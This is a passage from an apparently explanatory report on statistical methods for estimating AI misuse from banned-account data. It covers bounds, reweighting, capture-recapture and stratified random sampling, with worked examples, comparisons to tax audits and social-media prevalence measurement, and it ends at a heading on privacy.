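A reasonable assumption can narrow the range considerably. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar problem early in the pandemic, when only 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. The test results alone left almost the whole range of infection rates possible. Because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or a known contact, Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among the untested than among the tested. Together with assumptions about the tests' accuracy, this reduced the upper limit on the infection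 rate to 51.7%. In Italy, the same approach showed that at most 8.6% of infected people had died, compared with 12.5% of confirmed cases.

The equivalent assumption here is that lateral movement is no more common among missing accounts than among the 832. With d at 50%, this assumption narrows the range from 3–53% to 3–6.5%. The assumption is believable for accounts Anthropic banned but could not code, because thin records contain fewer techniques. It is much less believable for accounts Anthropic never noticed, since skilled intruders may be good at hiding.

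A more cautious analyst could cap the difference between the shares for missing and recorded accounts without assuming which is larger, as *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) does for surveys. If the shares differ by at most 10 percentage points, the range is 3% to 11.5%. The analyst has to justify the 10-point cap by argument, because nothing in the ban data supports it.

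Facts about the missing accounts can also narrow the range. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) does this with information such as survey response rates and known population averages. A provider might know that 60% of its uncoded accounts sent only a few short messages, none of which involved lateral movement. With d at 50%, this would lower the upper limit from 53% to 23%.

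### How unequal detection would have to be

Sensitivity analysis is a way to find what would overturn a conclusion. The next table gives this tipping point, calculated with the odds rule, for six activities in the study by Guru and colleagues.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts | Relative chance of inclusion that would reduce the true share to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any form of defence evasion | 84.4% | 5.4 times |
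| Misusing Claude Code | 80% | 4.0 times |
| Developing malware | 67.3% | 2.1 times |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% | 1.8 times |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% | 1.3 times |
| Weakening security defences | 54.9% | 1.2 times |

Crime statistics give a rough idea of how uneven detection could plausibly be. US victims of motor vehicle theft were about 2.7 times as likely to report the crime as victims of other property crimes. If detection of AI misuse were that uneven, it could overturn the last four claims in the table. The claim about defence evasion is harder to overturn, although it covers 32 techniques and a longer record is more likely to include at least one of them.

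The same idea works for averages and medians. Aronow and Lee's method limits the ratio between the highest and lowest inclusion probabilities to a value, γ. In *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) applied it to 847 Aymara students in Chile who took a university entrance test in mathematics and scored 502 on average. With γ = 9, the average would be between 410 and 591 if every Aymara student had taken the test. Assuming that the scores of all students were spread symmetrically narrowed the range to between 426 and 578.

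For a median, the limits are easy to find. The true median must lie between these two points in the recorded data:

lower point = 1 ÷ (1 + γ)

upper point = γ ÷ (1 + γ)

The median account in the study used 16 techniques. With γ = 3, an analyst with the full list of how many techniques each account used could replace that figure with a range from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

A tipping point does not show whether detection was that unequal. *Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025) points out that the tipping point also depends on what counts as overturning a conclusion. If the figure fell from 67% to 51%, "most accounts develop malware" would still be true, but many readers would consider 51% a different finding.

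A tipping point can also look safer than it is, because small advantages at successive stages multiply. An account that is 27% more likely than others to pass each of three stages is roughly twice as likely to enter the dataset.

### Reweighting

The repair for feedback loops, dividing by the chance of review, also works with an account's whole inclusion probability, π, if an analyst can estimate it. The corrected share is

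sum of 1/π for accounts with the behaviour ÷ sum of 1/π for all accounts in the dataset

In this invented example, users of a coding tool are three times as likely to enter the dataset as users of a chat window.

| | Coding tool | Chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the dataset | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Malware developers in the dataset | 480 | 60 | 540 |
| Inclusion probability | 30% | 10% | |
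| Estimated malicious accounts | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Estimated malware developers | 1,600 | 600 | 2,200 |

The raw share of malware developers is 67.5%, and the corrected share is 55%. But if the true inclusion probability for chat accounts were 5% instead of 10%, the corrected share would be 47%, and malware developers would no longer be a majority. The single number that reweighting gives can be as uncertain as a range, even though it looks more precise.

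Analysts can't estimate the inclusion probabilities from banned accounts alone. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) gives a mathematical example of two populations that produce identical data. In one, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and every case enters the data. In the other, high scores are more common, but a lower chance of entering the data exactly offsets this. The share of scores below 0.9 is 90% in the first population and 81.9% in the second, and no analysis of the selected scores could distinguish the two populations. Analysts need another source for the probabilities, such as a log of how staff chose cases or a random sample whose design fixes the weights.

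Reweighting cannot correct for actors who had no chance of being included in the data. *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), a paper on volunteer samples, assumes that everyone has some chance of inclusion. That assumption fails for someone who runs an open-weight model at home, and the dataset has no similar account to weight more heavily.

An analyst can combine reweighting with bounds in that case. If the example included another 1,000 actors who ran their own models, anywhere from none to all of them might develop malware. The share among all 5,000 actors would be between 44% (2,200 ÷ 5,000) and 64% (3,200 ÷ 5,000).

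### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

A provider's bans label some accounts as malicious, but the remaining accounts belong to both innocent users and offenders the provider missed. Machine-learning researchers call this positive and unlabelled data. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) introduced a way to train a classifier on it.

The key assumption is that every malicious account has the same chance, c, of a ban. If all bans are also correct, then

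chance of a ban = c × chance that the account is malicious

A provider can train a model to predict bans and divide each prediction by c, the share of malicious accounts that the provider bans. If c is 25%, an account with a 10% predicted chance of a ban has a 40% chance of being malicious. If the provider banned 1% of all accounts, 4% of all accounts are malicious.

Here c is recall, which the provider doesn't know. The provider can estimate it by averaging the model's predictions for banned accounts held out of training. This works if every account that looks like them is malicious, because the chance that such an account is banned is then c.

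The assumption that all offenders are equally likely to be banned fits ban data poorly. Suppose a platform has 1,000 noisy offenders and 1,000 quiet ones, and bans 500 of the noisy and 50 of the quiet. Recall is 27.5%, but the average predicted chance of a ban among the banned accounts is about 46%, because most of them are noisy. Dividing the 550 bans by 46% gives an estimate of about 1,200 offenders instead of 2,000. The estimate is too low even if the model can tell both kinds of offender from innocent users. The same method would also give each quiet offender only an 11% chance of being malicious.

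*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) explains that positive cases often have unequal chances of being labeled because those that resemble negative cases are harder to label, just as diseases with fewer symptoms are harder to diagnose. If that resemblance is the only reason some malicious accounts escape detection, the model can still rank accounts correctly from most to least likely to be malicious. The method is therefore better suited to choosing accounts for review than to estimating how many are malicious.

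### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed another correction in the 1970s for problems such as studying wages, which economists can observe only for people with jobs. His model has one equation for who enters the data and another for the outcome. It assumes that unmeasured influences on the two follow a joint bell curve. In a simple case,

average in the data = true average + k × λ

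Here k measures how strongly inclusion depends on the outcome, and λ is calculated from the normal distribution. λ is 0.80 when half of the cases enter the data and 1.75 when a tenth do.

Suppose a provider codes half of its flagged accounts in quiet weeks and a tenth in busy ones. The coded accounts have an average risk score of 44.0 in quiet weeks and 48.8 in busy weeks, perhaps because busy staff choose the most alarming cases. Applying the model to each type of week gives two equations, and solving them gives k ≈ 5 and a true average of about 40. The model uses the difference between the weeks to estimate what the average would be if staff coded every account.

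These numbers are invented, and the correction is valid only if the workload is unrelated to how dangerous the accounts are. A wave of serious attacks could break that condition by filling the queue and raising risk scores at the same time. If more dangerous attackers accounted for the whole 4.8-point gap, there would be no selection to correct, and 44 would be the right average for quiet weeks.

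The provider must also know what fraction of accounts entered the data. It can count the flagged accounts that staff didn't code, but not the malicious accounts that no channel flagged. Heckman's model might therefore correct for how staff chose which flagged accounts to code, but not for malicious accounts that were never flagged.

### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the number of cases that nobody noticed. Biologists developed it to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If few do, the lake must hold many fish that they haven't caught.

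In an invented example, classifiers find 400 malicious accounts, outside tips find 120, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The classifiers found 30 of the 120 accounts in the tips, or 25%. If they also found 25% of all malicious accounts, the total is

400 × 120 ÷ 30 = 1,600

The two lists contain 490 different accounts, which leaves 1,110 that neither channel found. The overlap is so small that chance alone makes the total uncertain by roughly 480 in either direction.

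*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a modern version of the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict and gives the basic assumptions. The population must not change between the two lists, everyone must have the same chance of capture, the lists must be independent, and the matching between them must be free of errors.

Each of these assumptions is doubtful for banned accounts. If a classifier gets an account banned on Monday, someone who would have reported it on Tuesday may not do so, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Investigators can also easily miss matches between the lists when actors change accounts. If they recognised only 20 of the 30 matches, the estimate would rise to 2,400.

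Dependence between the lists can be measured by an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a classifier finding an account that appears in a tip with the odds for other accounts. The number missing from both lists is

odds ratio × 370 × 90 ÷ 30

where 370 is the number found only by classifiers and 90 the number found only through tips.

| Odds ratio | Missing accounts | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
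| 0.5 | 555 | 1,045 |
| 1 (independent lists) | 1,110 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 2,220 | 2,710 |
| 3 | 3,330 | 3,820 |

The two lists can't show which row is right, because that depends on the accounts missing from both. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) proposes setting limits on the dependence between the lists and reporting the resulting range. An analyst who considers any odds ratio from 0.5 to 3 plausible would report 1,045 to 3,820.

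The odds ratio is above 1 if careless offenders are easy for both channels to find and careful ones are hard for both. Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that an estimate from two lists tends to be too low when people differ in how easy they are to find but each person is equally likely to appear on either list. In one of their examples, the lists contain 20% of the population, and the estimate is five ninths of the true total.

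But classifiers and tips may specialise in different offenders, which instead makes the estimate too high. Suppose there are 800 fraudsters and 800 malware developers. Tips find 120 fraudsters and no malware developers, while classifiers find 40 fraudsters and 360 malware developers. If six fraudsters are on both lists, the formula gives 400 × 120 ÷ 6 = 8,000, five times the true total of 1,600.

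*Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) recommends dividing the population into groups, so that the lists need to be independent only within each group. For the fraudsters, this gives 40 × 120 ÷ 6 = 800, which is correct. It gives no estimate for the malware developers, because tips never lead to them.

### The dispute over modern slavery

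The best-known recent argument about these estimates concerns victims of modern slavery, which includes forced labour and sexual exploitation. In 2014, the statistician Bernard Silverman estimated for the UK government that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 victims in 2013. Police, charities and other organisations had recorded 2,744 potential victims on five lists, but only about 8% appeared on more than one list. Silverman used multiple systems estimation, which uses more than two lists so that statisticians can allow for some dependence between them.

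*On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) argued that the range was far too narrow. Lists can be dependent because several agencies might notice the victims of careless traffickers, while competent traffickers escape them all. The original analysis allowed for dependence only between pairs of lists where a statistical test found evidence of it. When Whitehead and colleagues allowed for dependence between every pair, the central estimate hardly changed, but the range widened to 6,155–20,761.

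Vincent, Bales and colleagues defended the method in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). The critics replied in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020) that another reasonable model gave an estimate of 5,552, about half the original. This model fit the data better by one common measure, and the original model fit better by another. In the critics' simulations, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so as little as 39% of the time.

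Silverman accepted part of the criticism. *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2019) reports that a small proportion of the possible models produce rather different results. *Understanding the nature of modern slavery in the UK* (Silverman, 2020) calls the estimate "always tentative" and probably too low. The Office for National Statistics concluded in *Modern slavery in the UK* (2020) that there was no suitable method for counting victims accurately.

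Binette and Steorts tested the method on groups whose size was known. For example, 94 people were on the UK local authorities' list, and 40 of them were also on other lists. The researchers used only those 40 records to estimate the full 94, and did the same with other lists and countries. They found the results encouraging, although the four methods they tested underestimated the true number by roughly 15% to 40% on average. The test is also easier than the real task, because everyone in it had already come to some organisation's attention.

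The dispute continues. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommends multiple systems estimation as the least biased and most cost-efficient way to count UK victims of all types. The report comes from the Rights Lab in Nottingham, where Silverman was based when he published his 2019 paper, so it is not an entirely neutral source. But it also makes a practical recommendation that applies to AI companies. The Home Office merges several referrals of the same person into one record, which removes the record of overlap that the method needs. A provider should likewise record every channel that finds an account, even if the account was already banned through another channel.

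The critics have the stronger case about precision, because estimates from reasonable models differed by a factor of two even with five lists and thousands of cases. An AI provider might have only two lists, but it can make them more independent by having staff assess tips without seeing whether a classifier had flagged the account.

### Choosing a repair

| Question | Repair to try first | When the data can't answer it |
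|---|---|---|
| What share of malicious accounts shows a behaviour? | Bounds, then a tipping point | Plausible differences in detection would reverse the conclusion |
| What is the mix among all flagged accounts, if staff coded only some? | Reweighting, or Heckman's model for an average score | Nobody recorded how staff chose the accounts |
| Has the share of dangerous actors risen? | A tipping point for the change in detection | A plausible change in detection would explain the whole rise |
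| Which accounts should staff review next? | Learning from positive and unlabelled data | Past bans include no accounts of the relevant kind |
| How many malicious accounts did the provider miss? | Capture-recapture, with a range of odds ratios | The lists barely overlap, or some accounts could never appear on one of them |

Some figures can't be corrected. An analyst can't use banned accounts to calculate what share of all AI-assisted attackers write malware, because attackers who run their own models can't appear in the data and nobody knows how many there are. The analyst could guess that number, but the resulting percentage would depend mostly on the guess, so it is better to say that the share can't be calculated from this data.

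## Drawing a random sample of accounts

Most corrections to banned-account data fail because nobody knows how likely each account was to be caught. A provider can avoid this problem by choosing accounts for review at random, because it then sets each account's chance of being selected. The US tax authority, Meta and YouTube all use random samples to measure rule-breaking.

### Why a simple random sample finds too little

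Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious. A provider that reviews 10,000 accounts at random will find one on average, but it has a 37% chance of finding none and a 26% chance of finding at least two, which would make its estimate either zero or at least twice the true rate. To get within about 20% of the true rate, it would need to find about 96 malicious accounts, which would take about 960,000 reviews.

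Stratified random sampling requires reviewing far fewer accounts than simple random sampling. The provider divides the accounts into groups, called strata, reviews a larger share of the strata where it expects more misuse, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. A classifier's scores can be good enough to define the strata even when they are too unreliable to justify a ban. Poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

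### From a list of accounts to an estimate

The provider first defines the population and the unit. One workable choice is every account that sent a message in a given month, including those banned before the month ended. Without the banned accounts, the sample would measure only the misuse that the provider had missed.

It then scores every account it can. Accounts without a score, perhaps because they are too new, still need a chance of selection. YouTube puts videos without a score in their own stratum, while Pinterest gives such posts a typical score.

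Next, the provider divides the accounts by score and decides how many to review in each stratum. The estimate of the total is most precise when the number of reviews in a stratum is proportional to

accounts in the stratum × √(malicious share × (1 − malicious share))

The provider doesn't know in advance what share of accounts in each stratum is malicious, so it starts with a guess and updates it as results come in. It must review some accounts in every stratum, including the one with the lowest scores. A provider that skips the lowest stratum is assuming that its classifier misses nothing there, and the sample should test that assumption.

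Reviewers should judge each account without seeing its score. If they know that a classifier gave an account a high score, they may read it more suspiciously, and their judgments will partly reflect the score. Mixing accounts from all strata in one queue makes the score harder to guess.

Finally, the provider weights each malicious account by the inverse of its chance of selection, π. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which can also correct for uneven patrols or reviews:

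estimated number of malicious accounts = sum of 1/π over the malicious accounts found

An account with a 1 in 475 chance of selection gets a weight of 475 if it is selected, so it counts exactly once on average over all possible samples. The same weights can be used to estimate the composition of misuse. If the provider also records which product each sampled account used, one sample can provide separate estimates for chat, coding tools and the API.

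Instead of using strata, a provider can give each account its own probability of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day for posts. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and a small constant added to the score ensures that low-scoring posts can still be selected. In three policy areas, the share of sampled posts that broke the rules was 6 to 11 times as high as when Pinterest sampled by views alone.

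Pinterest uses its enforcement models to produce the risk scores, but not to decide whether a sampled post counts as a violation. When the company updates a scoring model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the two estimates agree within the margin of error. Statistics drawn from banned accounts have no similar protection against the influence of enforcement models.

### A sample from ten million accounts

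The next example uses invented numbers for a provider with 10 million accounts, of which 4,075 are malicious. The provider can afford 30,000 reviews.

| Score | Accounts | Malicious share | Malicious accounts | Reviews | Malicious accounts found, on average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 30% | 3,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 5 |
| Middle | 490,000 | 0.2% | 980 | 8,000 | 16 | 61.25 |
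| Low | 9,500,000 | 0.001% | 95 | 20,000 | 0.2 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.04% | 4,075 | 30,000 | 616 | |

Multiplying the average finds by their weights gives the correct numbers: 3,000, 980 and 95. A simple random sample of 30,000 accounts would contain about 12 malicious accounts. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be about 1,170 accounts, compared with about 340 for the stratified sample. Simple random sampling would need roughly 360,000 reviews to match the stratified sample's standard error.

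Repeating the sample would also show whether misuse is growing, which ban totals can't show. Comparing two samples of this size would reliably detect a change of about a third in the number of malicious accounts. Detecting smaller changes would take more reviews. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day in each policy area, and can usually detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

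### When reviewers find nothing

Reviewers would find no malicious accounts in 82% of samples from the low-score stratum, and the weighted estimate for 9.5 million accounts would then be zero. In most other samples they would find exactly one, and the estimate would be 475, five times the true number.

Finding none doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of the accounts is malicious, the chance that n random reviews all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance stays above 5% as long as p is less than about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 20,000 reviews with no finds, the limit is

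3 ÷ 20,000 × 9,500,000 = 1,425 accounts

The low-score stratum has only 2% of the malicious accounts in this example, but it contributes the most uncertainty. A typical sample would put the high-score stratum at 3,000 malicious accounts, give or take 180, and the middle stratum at 980, give or take 480. The low-score stratum could have anywhere from none to about 1,400. Lowering that upper limit to the true number, 95, would take 300,000 reviews.

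Even so, the sample allows an estimate of recall, which banned accounts alone can't provide. Suppose the provider bans all the malicious accounts in the high-score stratum and no others. Its true recall is 3,000 out of 4,075, or 74%. With the typical results for the high and middle strata, estimated recall would be between 56% and 75%, depending on how many malicious accounts are in the low-score stratum. The estimate covers only misuse that a reviewer can recognise from a single account, so actors who spread their work over many accounts or providers could still escape notice.

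### Reviewers who make mistakes

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. If they instead mistook 0.1% of harmless accounts for malicious ones, a low error rate for most kinds of human judgement, they would wrongly flag about 20 of the 20,000 accounts in the low-score stratum. With a weight of 475 each, these would add 9,500 false cases, compared with 95 true ones. The estimate for all 10 million accounts would more than triple.

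Changes in how reviewers work can also create a false trend. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the share of Instagram views showing nudity or sexual activity rose by about half in one quarter, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. Random sampling had removed the bias in which posts they saw, but it could not correct for changes in how they labelled them.

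The usual correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians developed in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from a simple relationship. Reviewers correctly flag some of the malicious accounts and wrongly flag some of the harmless ones, so

apparent share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

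Recall in this formula means the share of malicious accounts that reviewers recognise when they see them. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (apparent share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The correction works well only when misuse is common. In the table, reviewers have a recall of 90% and an actual false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the provider's estimate of that rate may be slightly wrong.

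| Stratum | True number | Uncorrected | Corrected, assuming 0.1% | Corrected, assuming 0.09% | Corrected, assuming 0.11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,000 | 2,707 | 3,000 | 3,001 | 2,999 |
| Middle | 980 | 1,371 | 980 | 1,034 | 926 |
| Low | 95 | 9,585 | 95 | 1,152 | −962 |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate barely matters in the high-score stratum, but in the low-score stratum it can change an estimate of 95 accounts to more than 1,000 or to a negative number. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value, the provider would have to have reviewers judge about 384,000 accounts that it knew to be harmless.

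Rechecking only the positive results takes much less work. The low-score stratum produces only about 20 positives, so experienced investigators can examine each one closely before it gets a weight of 475. Meta's *Prevalence* describes a related safeguard for its samples, in which two people may review the same post and a third settles any disagreement. Rechecking positives does not catch malicious accounts that the first reviewer cleared. The provider can estimate how often reviewers miss such accounts by slipping known offenders into the queue, although these will mostly be offenders of a familiar kind.

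### AI models as reviewers

AI models can review far more accounts than people can. Pinterest uses one to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues report that it makes decisions of comparable quality to people's at less than a tenth of the cost and in about a fifteenth of the time. To keep its main figures simple, the company doesn't usually apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to them. It tracks the model's error rates by having people review some of the sampled posts.

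Several recent papers adapt the correction to AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a margin of error for the corrected figure and a way to choose the calibration set, the cases with known answers used to measure the judge's mistakes. When misuse is rare, most of that set should be harmless accounts, because the false-positive rate then matters much more than recall.

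Calibration sets that are large enough for common outcomes are much too small for rare ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. It measured the model's errors on 164 pairs and used them to correct the results for a set of 65,704, assuming the error rates were the same throughout. The model was wrong about 3 of the 94 pairs that were not similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. In the low-score stratum, that rate would produce about 303,000 false cases. Three errors in 94 are also compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 9%.

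*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a judge's recall is only slightly higher than its false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It compares the correction with a method called prediction-powered inference:

estimate = share in the human-reviewed sample + λ × (AI's share in the large set − AI's share in the human-reviewed sample)

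Here λ controls how much the AI's results count. Suppose people review 8,000 middle-score accounts and find that 0.20% are malicious. The AI flags 0.30% of the same accounts and 0.33% of all 490,000. This suggests that the human sample contained slightly too few suspicious accounts, and with λ = 1 the estimate rises to 0.23%. The AI doesn't have to be right about individual accounts for this to work. But if people find no malicious accounts in their sample, as they usually would in the low-score stratum, they have very little to base an estimate on.

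The most serious problem is an AI judge that misses most violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions for customers and had a recall of only about 20%. In one batch, it reported no problems. The paper argues that someone who sees only that zero can't put any limit on the true rate without independent data from people. If a judge with 20% recall found nothing in the 20,000 low-score reviews, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 7,125 malicious accounts, five times the limit for a judge that missed nothing. If nobody knew the judge's recall, we couldn't calculate a limit.

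Combining AI and human review looks more promising. Suppose an AI model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% screens 500,000 low-score accounts instead of 20,000. The sample contains about five malicious accounts, and the model flags four or five of them along with about 5,000 harmless ones. Investigators then review only the flagged accounts, which is a quarter as many reviews as before for a sample 25 times as large.

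The least reliable figure is the model's 90% recall, which a provider would probably have measured on known offenders. If recall for malicious accounts with low scores were only 20%, investigators would confirm about one account, and the provider would estimate 21 malicious accounts in the stratum instead of 95. People therefore need to review some of the accounts that the model passed.

### What random tax audits cost

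The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some taxpayers because they look likely to owe money and others at random. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the random audits cover about 15,000 returns a year. The IRS draws these returns from strata based on income and claimed tax credits, and auditors check each one almost line by line. The agency uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people pay and what they owe, which a 2019 estimate put at $441 billion. It does not use the targeted audits to estimate how much individuals misreport.

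Random audits are understandably unpopular. Critics say they burden honest taxpayers and ignore known problem areas. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom work at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could both recover money and produce a good estimate. Using data from random audits between 2006 and 2014, they simulated choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000.

| Way of choosing returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that found less than $200 |
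|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts, with some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

Auditing the tax returns with the highest predicted underpayment found the most money, but the resulting estimate of average underpayment was off by 16.4%. The estimate also had a small spread, which would have made it look reliable. Adding some random audits reduced the bias to 6.1%.

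Henderson and colleagues propose adaptive bin sampling, which sorts tax returns into strata by predicted underpayment. It selects returns at random within each stratum but samples more heavily from the riskier strata, and Horvitz–Thompson weights then remove the bias this causes in the estimates. Audits chosen this way found only 5% less money than pure targeting, but the estimates varied twice as much as those from a fully random sample. Another version of the method found $40.5 million and reduced the spread of the estimates to 24.5%.

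This suggests that AI providers could measure misuse without giving up much enforcement. But underpaying tax is far more common than using an AI model for crime. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200 in underpaid tax, whereas only about one account in 2,450 is malicious in the ten-million-account example. A provider that copied the method with 600 reviews would learn almost nothing about accounts with low scores.

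### What social media companies measure

Social media companies use random samples because they can learn little from removals about what they miss. By 2021, more than 97% of the hate speech Facebook removed had been found by its own systems before anyone reported it. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate didn't show what the company was missing, and called prevalence its most important measure.

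Meta usually defines prevalence as the share of views that went to rule-breaking content. Reviewers label a random sample of views, and for some rules Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. When violations are too rare to measure precisely, Meta publishes only an upper limit, such as 0.04% for terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, finding no violations in a simple random sample of 7,500 views would justify that limit.

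AI conversations have no audience, so Meta's figures for fake accounts are a closer model than its figures for views. Meta samples active Facebook accounts and labels each one as fake or not. The estimated share of fake accounts is much steadier than the number of removals. Meta told the UK Parliament that it removed 1.4 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. In a filing under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) reported that removals rose 59%, from 692 million in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same two quarters, the estimated share of fake accounts rose from about 4% to 5%.

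*How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (Schultz, 2019) explains why the number of removals varies so much. A spammer may try to create a million accounts from one internet address, and Facebook can remove them all within minutes. These accounts add a million to the removal count but never count as active, so they don't affect prevalence. Mass-produced accounts could have inflated Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the same way. A sample of active accounts would show how much misuse remained after those bans.

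Schultz also points out that "fake" covers both abusive accounts and harmless mistakes, such as a personal profile for a pet. A provider that sampled for "violations" would have a similar problem if it counted ordinary users in unsupported countries together with malware developers.

YouTube publishes a violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes a design much like the one for ten million accounts. YouTube sorts videos into four strata by a classifier's score, with a fifth for videos without a score, and every day it adjusts the number of reviews in each stratum using results from the previous 90 days. Barnett tested the design on a hypothetical population with 4,000 reviews a day. The lowest-risk stratum had 80% of views and got 52% of reviews, while the highest-risk stratum had 1% of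 views and got 6% of reviews.

In that test, the standard error was 0.054 percentage points for a true rate of 0.2%, about a quarter less than with a simple random sample. The gain is smaller than in the ten-million-account example because Barnett's strata differ much less in risk. Doubling the number of scored strata to eight reduced the error by only another 4%, so a provider probably doesn't need many strata.

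Barnett, whose assessment Google paid for, concludes that the method is statistically sound. He did not evaluate the classifier or the quality of the human reviews, and reviewer error matters a great deal when the rate is this low.

The rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in late 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in late 2024, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. Rule changes can affect such a trend even when the sampling is perfect. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that a stricter policy on online gambling slightly raised the rate in 2025.

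Companies can also attribute changes in a sampled rate to real-world events, as Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) does for a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook from 0.15–0.16% of views to 0.20–0.21%. That explanation is easier to believe for a random sample than for a count of removals, although a change in reviewing could still have contributed.

Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, but nearly everything an AI provider would need to review is private.

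### What OpenAI has estimated about rare conversations

The closest precedent from an AI company is about mental health rather than crime. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often people show signs of distress while using ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
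| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The user figures are three to seven times as high as the message figures. The definitions in the suicide row differ slightly, since only the message figure includes implicit signs.

These estimates show that an AI company can measure something rare among all its users and publish the result. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It also says its detection has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, but it doesn't give the rate of false positives or missed cases. The false positive rate could greatly change the result. Suppose, hypothetically, that detection flagged 0.07% of users and caught 80% of the real cases. The true share would be about 0.075% if detection wrongly flagged 0.01% of other users,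 but about 0.025% if it wrongly flagged 0.05% of them.

Another possible shortcut is to look for misuse in the random samples that providers already use to study ordinary customers, but this can be misleading if the samples exclude banned users. For a 2026 analysis of how people's use of ChatGPT develops, OpenAI took a 0.1% sample of users with accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, but left out anyone it had banned. That makes sense for studying ordinary use, but if the provider in the ten-million-account example had banned all 3,000 malicious accounts with high scores, a sample without banned users would represent only 1,075 of the 4,075 malicious accounts.

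### Whether random review wastes investigators' time

Investigators have good reason to prefer reviewing suspicious accounts. In the ten-million-account example, 28,000 of the 30,000 reviews go to the middle and low strata and find about 16 malicious accounts. If each review took ten minutes, those 28,000 would take almost 4,700 hours, or a year's work for two to three people. The same people could find a malicious account in every three or four reviews if they reviewed only high-scoring accounts.

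The provider can avoid some of this work by planning ahead. If investigators already review every high-score account, those reviews can serve as the high-score stratum with a weight of 1, and only the other strata need extra work. AI screening can reduce that work further. Sampling also doesn't have to be continuous, since an annual estimate of recall would be much better than none.

Random reviews also help enforcement. The IRS uses its random audits to discover new kinds of underpayment and to train the model it uses to target other audits. For an AI provider, random reviews would also weaken the feedback loop between past bans and future detection. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford a few extra reviewers, but experienced investigators are harder to find, so it makes sense to reserve them for accounts that another reviewer has already found suspicious.

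### Privacy and Clio

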